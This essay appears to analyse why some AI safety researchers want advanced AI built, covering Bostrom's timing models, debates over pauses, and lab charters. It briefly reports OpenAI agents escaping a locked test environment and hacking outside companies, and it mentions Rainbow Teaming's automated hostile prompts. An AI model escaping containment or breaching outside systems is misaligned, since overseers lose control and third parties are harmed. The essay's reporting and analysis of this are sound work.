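# Techno-optimist motivations among AI safety researchers who want advanced AI built rather than halted

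## Who these researchers are and what they disagree about

Some people work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they want the world to have it. They think it could cure major diseases, speed up science and end poverty, but also that it could go catastrophically wrong. Techno-optimist safety researchers, as the term is used here, want advanced AI built and work on its safety chiefly to obtain its benefits. Restraint-minded researchers work on the same risks but want companies or governments to pause development, ban it, or hold it back until strong conditions are met.

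In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune makes an unusually direct case for building advanced AI. He works on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to pursue it. He starts with the benefits. People are losing children to leukaemia and parents to Alzheimer's, others lack food and clean water, and Clune thinks superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could relieve or even end much of this. He then argues that humanity will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He adds that methods he or others at the company have worked on during their careers can also find a model's weaknesses automatically. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates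 a wide variety of hostile prompts to expose failures that developers can then patch.

Clune's hope that AI will cure leukaemia explains why he is glad that somebody is building it, but not why he should be one of the builders. If self-improving AI is coming regardless, then so are the cures, and his work changes only how soon and how safely they arrive. To justify taking part, he also needs to claim that careful builders make a difference. Anyone who holds the techno-optimist position needs some version of both this hope about outcomes and this belief about their own influence.

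### Who counts as a safety researcher

Clune is a borderline case, since he is known mainly for self-improving algorithms. The core members do technical work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The group also includes evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and policy staff, who draft company rules and proposals for governments. Many of these people work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

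Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal for tools to slow AI development if necessary. Their job titles give a rough picture of the work safety researchers do. A copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (2026) includes an alignment team lead, a specialist in "misalignment preparedness" and a security engineer who evaluates frontier risks. It also includes a recruiter and an account executive, so not everyone who signed is a safety researcher.

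Lab leaders who came from safety work are harder to classify. The best known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who co-wrote an early technical paper on AI safety problems in 2016 and whose later essays describe what AI could do for health and poverty. Outsiders often quote lab leaders. For example, the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* illustrates the promise of medical cures with clips of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who is not a safety researcher.

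Leaders attract attention because they give the interviews and make the decisions, but this also makes them poor guides to everyone else's views. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that leaders have an outsized amount of both equity and influence. They also raise the money and answer for the company in public, so a leader who lost faith in the benefits would have more to lose by admitting it than an evaluator would. Most evaluators and alignment staff publish no essays. Of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's list, 70 had added a public comment.

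### How fast to go

Views on speed form a range with at least five recognisable positions:

- Accelerate without steering. Adherents of effective accelerationism (e/acc) hold that technological progress, AI included, should go as fast as possible with little steering.
- Build while making it safe. Clune would keep developing self-improving AI and increase the safety effort as the systems grow more powerful.
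- Pace it, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to support an international effort to make this possible.
- Pause until conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter against developing superintelligence before there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprints the wording.
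- Ban it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would close the gates to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), and would have people build other kinds of AI instead.

The lines between these positions are not sharp. The Future of Life Institute's letter uses the word "prohibition", but its conditions make the proposal a pause with no end date. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't call for a pause, only for the ability to brake if needed, and its signatories disagree among themselves.

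Techno-optimist safety researchers mostly belong under "build" and "pace". They differ from e/acc in wanting AI development steered, and by late 2026 many also wanted it slowed. For example, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI built, but not fast. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), he argues that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself by securing infrastructure, guarding against rogue agents and inventing new protective measures, but he calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him hoping that voluntary slowdowns become common until the labs have shared safety standards.

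*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but even he has shifted. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, he said the industry might have to pace development so that society could harden itself.

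Where someone works is a weak clue to their views. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its Claude models. In the essay announcing the move, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He also wrote that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of anyone developing superintelligence. His views on how fast to build AI are much closer to those of researchers who favor restraint than to Clune's. The disagreement is not new. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field were asked what mistakes the safety movement had made. Some named its advocacy of an unhelpful pause, and some named its support for the leading AI companies, which they said had fueled a race.

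### Values and beliefs about how the world works

A distinction from political science helps sort these disagreements. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Peter Haas (1992) studied networks of experts who advise governments on problems that officials do not understand well, such as damage to the ozone layer. He called such a network an epistemic community if its members share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy project.

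A principled belief is about what is good or right, such as whose lives count or what risks one group may impose on another. A causal belief is about how the world works, such as how likely AI is to escape human control or what a pause would achieve. Haas used these two kinds of belief to tell groups apart. Interest groups and social movements share principled beliefs but not causal ones, and the reverse is true of professions. In his example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians, who share a programme as well as a discipline, may form an epistemic community.

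Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that scholars had barely developed the idea of epistemic communities since and had mostly applied it to groups of scientists. The distinction between the two kinds of belief is useful without the rest of the theory. Many AI safety people want the same future but disagree about what would bring it about, so they do not look like a single epistemic community on the question of a pause.

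Carlsmith gives a numerical example in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In it, two countries can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it falls to 10 per cent. Two researchers with identical values, who both care about survival above all, could disagree about whether to pause solely because they expect the rival to act differently. One expects the rival to rush whatever happens and so favours rushing, since a 50 per cent risk is lower than 60. The other expects the rival to hold back and so favours a pause, which lowers the risk from 50 per cent to 10.

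These invented numbers illustrate how much the choice depends on whether you expect the rival to rush. Let *p* be the probability that the rival rushes, and assume that your country wins if it rushes. Rushing then carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction whatever the rival does, while holding back carries a risk of 10 + 50*p* per cent. Holding back is therefore better for survival whenever *p* is below 0.8. A researcher who also cares which country ends up in charge will switch to rushing at some lower value of *p*, and that choice rests partly on a principled belief.

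Carlsmith concludes that people are too quick to see a prisoner's dilemma here, the comparison in Axios's headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing no matter what the other does. In Carlsmith's example, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. But if each country assumes that the other will race, both race. Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation must have this structure, because some governments or companies may not believe in the danger at all and would race regardless. He also lists practical ways restraint could backfire, such as concentrating power over AI in a few hands or ceding ground to authoritarian states. He still thinks a wiser civilisation would restrain itself considerably as it approached transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and science at least as much as the industrial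 revolution did. He accepts that this would delay the benefits.

In *I wanted to make the future good, not save it*, the blogger aelerinya describes planning for years to work on making the world better, then becoming convinced that AGI could come soon and destroy everything. Aelerinya's hope is close to Clune's, but aelerinya concludes that people must either pause or solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. They disagree partly about what will happen, because Clune thinks that self-improving AI is inevitable. They may also disagree about values, since aelerinya had always been content for the good future to come a bit later, while Clune writes about people who are dying now.

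The two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's letter differ in the same way. Whether scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe is mostly a matter of causal belief, while the demand for public support is a matter of principle. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defended that demand on principle, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the public needs a much stronger say in decisions about its future. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global prohibition, but when a reader asked him about the letter in 2025, he had not signed it because he was unsure how much public support society should require before allowing a technology that is otherwise safe.

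### Why motives are hard to read

A researcher at a frontier lab might say she works there because AI will cure diseases. She may be entirely sincere, but she also has a well-paid job that depends on the company continuing to build AI, and the company tells the public the same thing. Her beliefs, her salary or the company's message could each lead her to say this, so her statement alone cannot show which one motivates her.

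Company ideals deserve some suspicion, given their record. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) cites Google's "don't be evil" and OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity as mottos that tend to lose their meaning under competition. Anthropic's equivalent is the "race to the top", the idea that a careful and successful lab pushes its rivals to adopt safer practices. Bau recommends holding the idealists to their ideals rather than becoming cynical. That is sensible advice about companies, but it doesn't tell us what any one employee believes. Employees' language does overlap with their company's. For example, one OpenAI employee, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, first restates OpenAI's position on human control and then strongly agrees with it.

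Carlsmith planned to accept Anthropic shares, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and he conceded that owning them could bias his judgement about safety. In the comments on his essay, another Anthropic employee doubted that shares had much effect on their own decisions, and thought friends, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were more likely sources of bias. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

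According to one employee in the same discussion, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. An employee who intends to give most of their shares away would then have an unselfish reason to want the company to prosper, which could bias their judgement much as greed would.

Haas was more hopeful about experts. He thought that shared values and causal beliefs could outweigh career interests, and that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their account of cause and effect. But he also observed that ties within the community give members moral support and discourage them from recanting. Both effects are plausible inside a lab and among advocates of a pause, who also have colleagues and reputations.

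What researchers do can show their motives more clearly than what they say, especially when they give something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which makes a financial motive hard to believe. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job. Hubinger's motive is harder to infer, since he may think he can reduce the risk from inside or may simply like the work.

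A personal essay gives a researcher's reasons in the order and with the emphasis they chose, though it is written for an audience. Founding documents commit a company more than they describe its staff, and they are useful because outsiders can later hold the company to them. Writing on defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies ahead of threatening ones, can show whether an author is enthusiastic about all progress or only some of it. A joint statement gives the minimum its signatories agree on. Surveys and interviews reach people who never write essays, but those people may give a stranger the answer that sounds best.

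Philosophical arguments are the least direct evidence of any individual's motives. A sound argument that delaying AI leads to more deaths can establish how much a person must care about people alive today, and how small they must think the danger is, for wanting AI soon to make sense. It cannot show that anyone took a job because of that argument.

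## The argument that delay costs lives

Roughly 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, then each year of delay means losing people it could have saved, so AI safety researchers also have a reason to want it soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument in two papers written 23 years apart. He reached different conclusions about how fast to develop AI, mainly because the papers consider the interests of different people.

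### Why "Astronomical Waste" ranks safety above speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. A civilisation with very advanced technology could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people with good lives. Until it does, the stars' energy goes to waste. The supercluster has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion lives. If computer-simulated minds count as well, the figure rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

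Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing and counts people who do not exist yet, should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict. Delay loses a little of that future wellbeing, which seems to favour building technology as fast as possible, but extinction would lose all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reckoned that cutting the risk of losing the future by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

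The last part of the paper considers a different moral view, called the person-affecting view. It holds that morality concerns how life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway, and that nobody is worse off because a possible person never came into being. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the living, and Bostrom estimated the loss at about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive at the time. But those people will also die if life-saving technology comes too late for them. Bostrom wrote that someone who holds this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe.

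### A model that counts people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out where that balance lies, which the 2003 paper did not attempt. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die later without the operation. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one critics have made with Russian roulette, which a sensible person declines to play.

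The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

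That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If AI medicine gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the same formula would put the limit at one third. The choice between now and never is also artificial, since most people who want a pause expect it to make a later launch safer.

Bostrom therefore models a launch that can be delayed. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀, which he sets at 2.5 per cent to match a life expectancy of 40 years. After a successful launch, the rate drops to *m*₁, about 0.07 per cent. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year until the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the added safety saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. His equations imply that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which the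 risk shrinks.

The table below applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 per cent. That figure is high, but the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, estimates about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
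| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | none | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1 per cent |

The best wait before launching advanced AI is longest when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. This is because if research barely helps, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk, while if it works quickly, a short wait is enough. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch immediately. Never launching is best only if the risk starts out extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

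Even on its own terms, Bostrom's model favours launching too early when the delay would be short, because it overstates how many people would die while waiting. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, regardless of age. This gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, so the model's figure for the first year is over three times too high. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, using the real death rate in the same stopping rule lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6 per cent. For a wait of decades, the right figure lies between the two, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

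Bostrom tests several refinements. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely changes the danger of dying soon. Risk aversion also lengthens it. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, even though the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. The best wait gets shorter if life after AI would be much better as well as longer.

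Splitting the wait into two periods, before and after a system capable of AGI exists, makes a bigger difference. In the first period, researchers can study only weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their own work, so Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by slower gains. A pause at that stage therefore improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and in some of them it is to reach that point faster than we otherwise would.

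This is close to what many techno-optimist safety researchers say they want, and it does not support accelerating without steering. But the motto depends on an assumed burst of safety progress and on developers being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a lab that rushed to that point might be unable to stay paused without losing its lead.

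### How much safety must a year buy?

A simpler calculation considers only whether to delay AI by one year. It does not come from Bostrom or anyone else in the literature. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if AI is built now, *m* the yearly death rate of people now alive, and *d* the amount by which waiting a year reduces *p*.

Suppose a living person has a probability *p* of being killed by AI if developers launch it now and a probability *m* of dying from other causes within a year, and that a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by *d*. The person's chance of reaching AI's benefits is 1 − *p* if developers launch now and (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) if they wait a year. Waiting gives the better chance if *d* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). With *p* at 10 per cent and *m* at 0.75 per cent, the break-even point is about 0.7 percentage points. A year's wait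 is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 9, but not if it cuts it only to 9.5.

Counting deaths gives nearly the same answer. About 62 million people die during a year of waiting, while one percentage point of extinction risk, in a world of just over eight billion people, equals more than 80 million expected deaths. The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls as the danger rises. At Irving's estimate of 50 per cent, it is under 0.4 points, because the people who die while waiting had only an even chance of reaching the benefits.

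The reduction in risk needed to justify waiting varies widely around the average. It is only 0.06 percentage points for a healthy 20-year-old with a yearly death rate of 0.07 per cent, but 4.7 points for someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year. Bostrom notes that in his model, people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If society should give extra weight to the worst off, as some philosophers think, the best launch date is earlier. That may be part of the appeal for Clune, whose case for building AI begins with dying children and parents.

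The example omits the ordinary year that people live during the wait, which they keep even if AI later goes wrong. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, counting that year lowers the break-even point only from 0.7 points to 0.6. If success would bring 200 years, the break-even point would fall to about 0.2. So the case for hurrying depends heavily on AI defeating ageing itself, and much less on its curing particular diseases. The example also omits the time new treatments would take to reach patients, but that lag would follow a launch in either year and hardly affects the comparison.

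Other omissions favour building sooner. A pause might fail to hold, or the world might become more dangerous in the meantime, for instance if people use existing AI to design weapons. Misaligned AI also might not kill everyone, which would make the gamble less bad than *p* implies.

*d* is by far the hardest quantity to estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Amodei written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the United States could probably make the risk that small by slowing down without an international agreement.

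Even a long delay could benefit people alive today. Suppose that ten years of slowdown cut the risk from AI from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. At the current death rate, about 7 per cent of people now alive would die in the meantime, but a living person's chance of reaching the benefits would still rise from 70 per cent to 88 per cent. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support a long pause. To oppose it on these grounds, they would have to doubt that it would reduce the risk that much.

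### If future generations count

For someone who gives full weight to everyone who might ever live, 62 million deaths in a year are a terrible loss but a tiny fraction of what is at stake. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance *q* that AI is never built, or that another disaster such as an engineered pandemic ends civilisation first. The formula is the same with *q* in place of *m*, so waiting is better if *d* is greater than *q*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

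If *q* is 0.1 per cent a year and *p* is 10 per cent, a year's wait has to lower the risk by only 0.09 percentage points, about an eighth of the earlier figure. This is the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" with a modest background danger added. But if *q* is 1 per cent, the break-even point rises to 0.9 points, which is higher than the figure for ordinary deaths alone, so counting future generations favours waiting only if the background danger is low.

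Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, reaches a similar conclusion that humanity should wait until the proportional gain in safety each year is no greater than the yearly danger from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble with a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He also worried that even riskier gambles would be rational for selfish actors, who care mainly about their own survival. Better safety techniques could then make AI less dangerous to build but also tempt such people to launch it too early.

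The formula treats a world that never builds AI as a total loss. That fits Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk, which includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Many people would disagree. If a world much like ours, lasting for thousands of years, would be a good outcome, then a permanent halt is far better than extinction and should count for less in *q*.

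The death rate is the only input to these calculations that is a matter of record. The risk of catastrophe, the safety gained from a year of research, the chance of never building AI and the lifespan that AI medicine would make possible are all uncertain causal beliefs. Principled beliefs determine whether possible people count, whether a year of life in the 2500s matters less than one now, how much priority the worst off deserve, and how bad a permanent halt would be. As in Carlsmith's example of the two rival countries, researchers with the same values can disagree about a pause, because they differ on how much a year of research would improve safety. A researcher's wish to build AI soon therefore doesn't show that she cares little about future generations.

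Publishing the argument also doesn't prove that someone accepts its premises. In the opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the question of how to reduce existential risk, and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best. In a reply he apparently wrote in the forum discussion, he says that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one. People at the labs know the argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), but this shows only that he thought it worth sharing, not that he agrees with it.

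### Could a pause become permanent?

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban. He suggests that people might keep putting off the launch, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water, even though they are willing in principle. Or each successive group of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

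The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, makes an economic case for the same fear. The blogger attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and to a huge rise in investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. Restarting would be difficult. The essay concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and that now may be the best time to build it.

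These premises support a long delay better than a permanent one. If chips keep improving, the cost of training a powerful model keeps falling, and eventually someone can restart development without a large investment. The distinction may be little comfort to people now alive, since a large share of them would die during a 40-year delay. It matters much more to anyone who counts future generations, because 40 years is a negligible part of the future and a permanent halt could forfeit most of it.

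Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI and wants dangerous development stopped soon, thinks that if we stopped AI development, there would be little risk of it not restarting for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she finds the opposing view so odd that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as wonderful as its supporters think, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also asks why the present generation should trust itself so much more than later generations to make the decision.

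Some pauses are temporary, and others lead to a permanent halt. Biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, drew up safety rules and resumed work within a couple of years. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its older nuclear plants, and it eventually abandoned nuclear power altogether. But other countries kept building reactors. To halt AI permanently, governments would have to enforce a ban everywhere for centuries, while the technology became cheaper and the rewards for breaking the ban stayed enormous.

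Opponents of a pause often warn that rivals would cheat. This warning is in tension with the fear that a pause would become permanent. Either could happen, but a pause that is likely to collapse is unlikely to last forever. Bostrom acknowledges the tension, noting that strict worldwide enforcement raises the risk that a ban never ends, while weak enforcement leaves AI to covert programmes and the least cooperative states.

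The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends heavily on the kind of pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one lab stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals do not stop too. Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leading lab to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. Neither plan carries much risk of a permanent halt, so the objection applies mainly to international prohibitions.

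Even there it is not decisive. Suppose a global ban had a 5 per cent chance of never ending, and that this would be as bad as extinction. By the same formula, the ban would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points if *p* were 10 per cent, but only 2.6 points if *p* were 50 per cent. Someone who shares Irving's estimate of the danger could take the possibility of a permanent ban seriously and still want the ban. wolajacy's conclusion requires a smaller danger, a higher chance of permanence, or little faith that safety research would achieve much with the extra time.

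### Gambling with other people's lives

All these calculations address whether the gamble is a good one, not who is entitled to take it. In *Stop!*, a plea to the people building frontier AI, the technology investor Geoff Ralston (2026) writes, "Humanity's future is not yours to gamble with." A heart patient can agree to surgery after hearing the odds, but nobody has asked eight billion people whether they accept a 10 per cent chance of death in return for a chance at a much longer life.

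People who imposed risks on the whole world in the past used much stricter limits. *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform* (2025) collects some examples. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly thought the atomic bomb should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. When physicists worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, they took comfort from an estimate that the chance was at most two in a hundred million. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that even this was too high, since it amounted to 120 expected deaths. A 10 per cent risk is five million times the collider estimate.

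The comparison is of limited force because the collider could not save anyone's life, and people reasonably accept more danger from an operation than from a physics experiment. Ralston answers that AI can save lives without superintelligence, through specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If such systems cut death rates substantially, waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom accepts the principle. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if we were confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 per cent. He doubts that medical AI will lower death rates quickly, because treatments must go through clinical trials and take time to reach patients around the world, but he doesn't estimate the probability.

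The best reply to the demand for consent builds on Bostrom's remark that the baseline is not safe. Nobody consented to dying of old age or cancer, and a government that delays a cure also risks people's lives. The objection cannot require everyone's agreement, because a healthy student could then veto the launch and a dying patient could veto the delay, leaving no permissible option.

This reply doesn't give a company the right to decide. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when an operation is the patient's best chance, and societies can seek their members' consent through elections, legislatures and treaties. Many people also think killing someone is morally worse than failing to save them. On that view, a launch that wiped out humanity would be a graver wrong than a delay that let the same number of people die. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculations weigh the two equally. A researcher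 could accept every number in his model and still agree with the Future of Life Institute's letter that superintelligence should wait for strong public support.

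## What the labs' mission statements and founding documents commit them to

The mission statements and founding documents of companies that build advanced AI can be compared on four points: which benefits the company names, whether it argues for building advanced AI or takes that for granted, what would make it stop, and who decides how far development goes.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab and published its Charter, a short list of principles, in 2018. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It promised to distribute the benefits broadly but did not say what they would be.

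OpenAI assumed that somebody would build AGI and argued only for its own involvement. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

In the best-known clause of its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

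This clause would end a race without stopping the technology. OpenAI's researchers would join the other project, so AGI might even arrive sooner. That suits someone who wants AGI built safely and does not mind who builds it. A researcher who favors restraint would get much less from the clause, and would gain only if the leading project slowed down once freed from competition.

The clause would also be hard to trigger. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's values, attitude to safety and chances of success, and the rival would have to come close to building AGI "before we do". The clause was meant to prevent a close race, but when two labs are a few months apart, each can expect to finish first, so neither has to give way.

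OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the Charter's promise to step aside and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026, its chief executive published new principles, which Euronews (2026) reported no longer included the promise to step aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not mention the Charter or explain the omission, although he promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

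Altman describes the benefits much more fully than the Charter did. He hopes for new scientific discoveries, more meaningful lives and a future in which everyone can live excellently. He presents a choice between superintelligence controlled by a few companies and superintelligence controlled by people in general, which leaves out the option of not building it. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This goes further than the Charter, because OpenAI itself would wait. But he doesn't specify what would trigger such a wait, and he reserves the right to change the principles as OpenAI learns more.

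### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve tax-exempt status. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", unconstrained by any need to make money. In 2021 it changed this to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In 2022 it added that its AI would "safely" benefit humanity. For 2024 it removed the references to safety and freedom from financial pressure, leaving one sentence stating that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

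The last edit, which removed "safely", attracted the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the word had been in every earlier filing, but the versions she reproduces contain it only from 2022. Before that, OpenAI wrote of "safe" AI. The Charter had also already stated the mission in almost the same words as the sentence that remained after the last edit. The edit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders had stopped caring about safety. The 2021 edit is more informative about building AI, because it changed OpenAI's stated goal from helping the world make safe AI to making it itself.

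Even so, deleting the word could matter in a dispute. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, wrote that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. Gioino quotes OpenAI's defence that its words and approach changed to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity.

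The shorter mission still constrains OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends non-profit control of OpenAI, argues that any wish to build AGI must come second to the legal purpose of making it benefit everyone. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." On this reading, a board that concluded that AGI would harm humanity would have to stop building it, even without a stopping clause. But the board would have to reach that conclusion itself, while investors who had paid for AGI expected a return.

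### Anthropic's case for building

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) begins by saying that the company believes AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, but is not confident it will go well. It contains little about cures or prosperity. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries rather than years or decades. Someone worried mainly about the harm of delay could not easily share that preference, because everyone now alive would die before such a transition ended.

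Anthropic's case for building advanced AI is that safety research requires it. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by judging answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods behave as models grow. If large models prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from studying them.

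These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but starting a new company that trains them needs further justification. Anthropic gave one in a footnote, arguing that studying a model's inner workings or changing its training requires developing models internally. It also recognised the risk that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

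Anthropic's *Core views* is unusually clear about when a lab would want AI development to stop. It describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing safety methods are nearly good enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a major research effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the world must not build one. In that case, Anthropic would try to prove the danger and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent development. If the situation were nearly that bad, the company might support halting AI progress while safety research continued.

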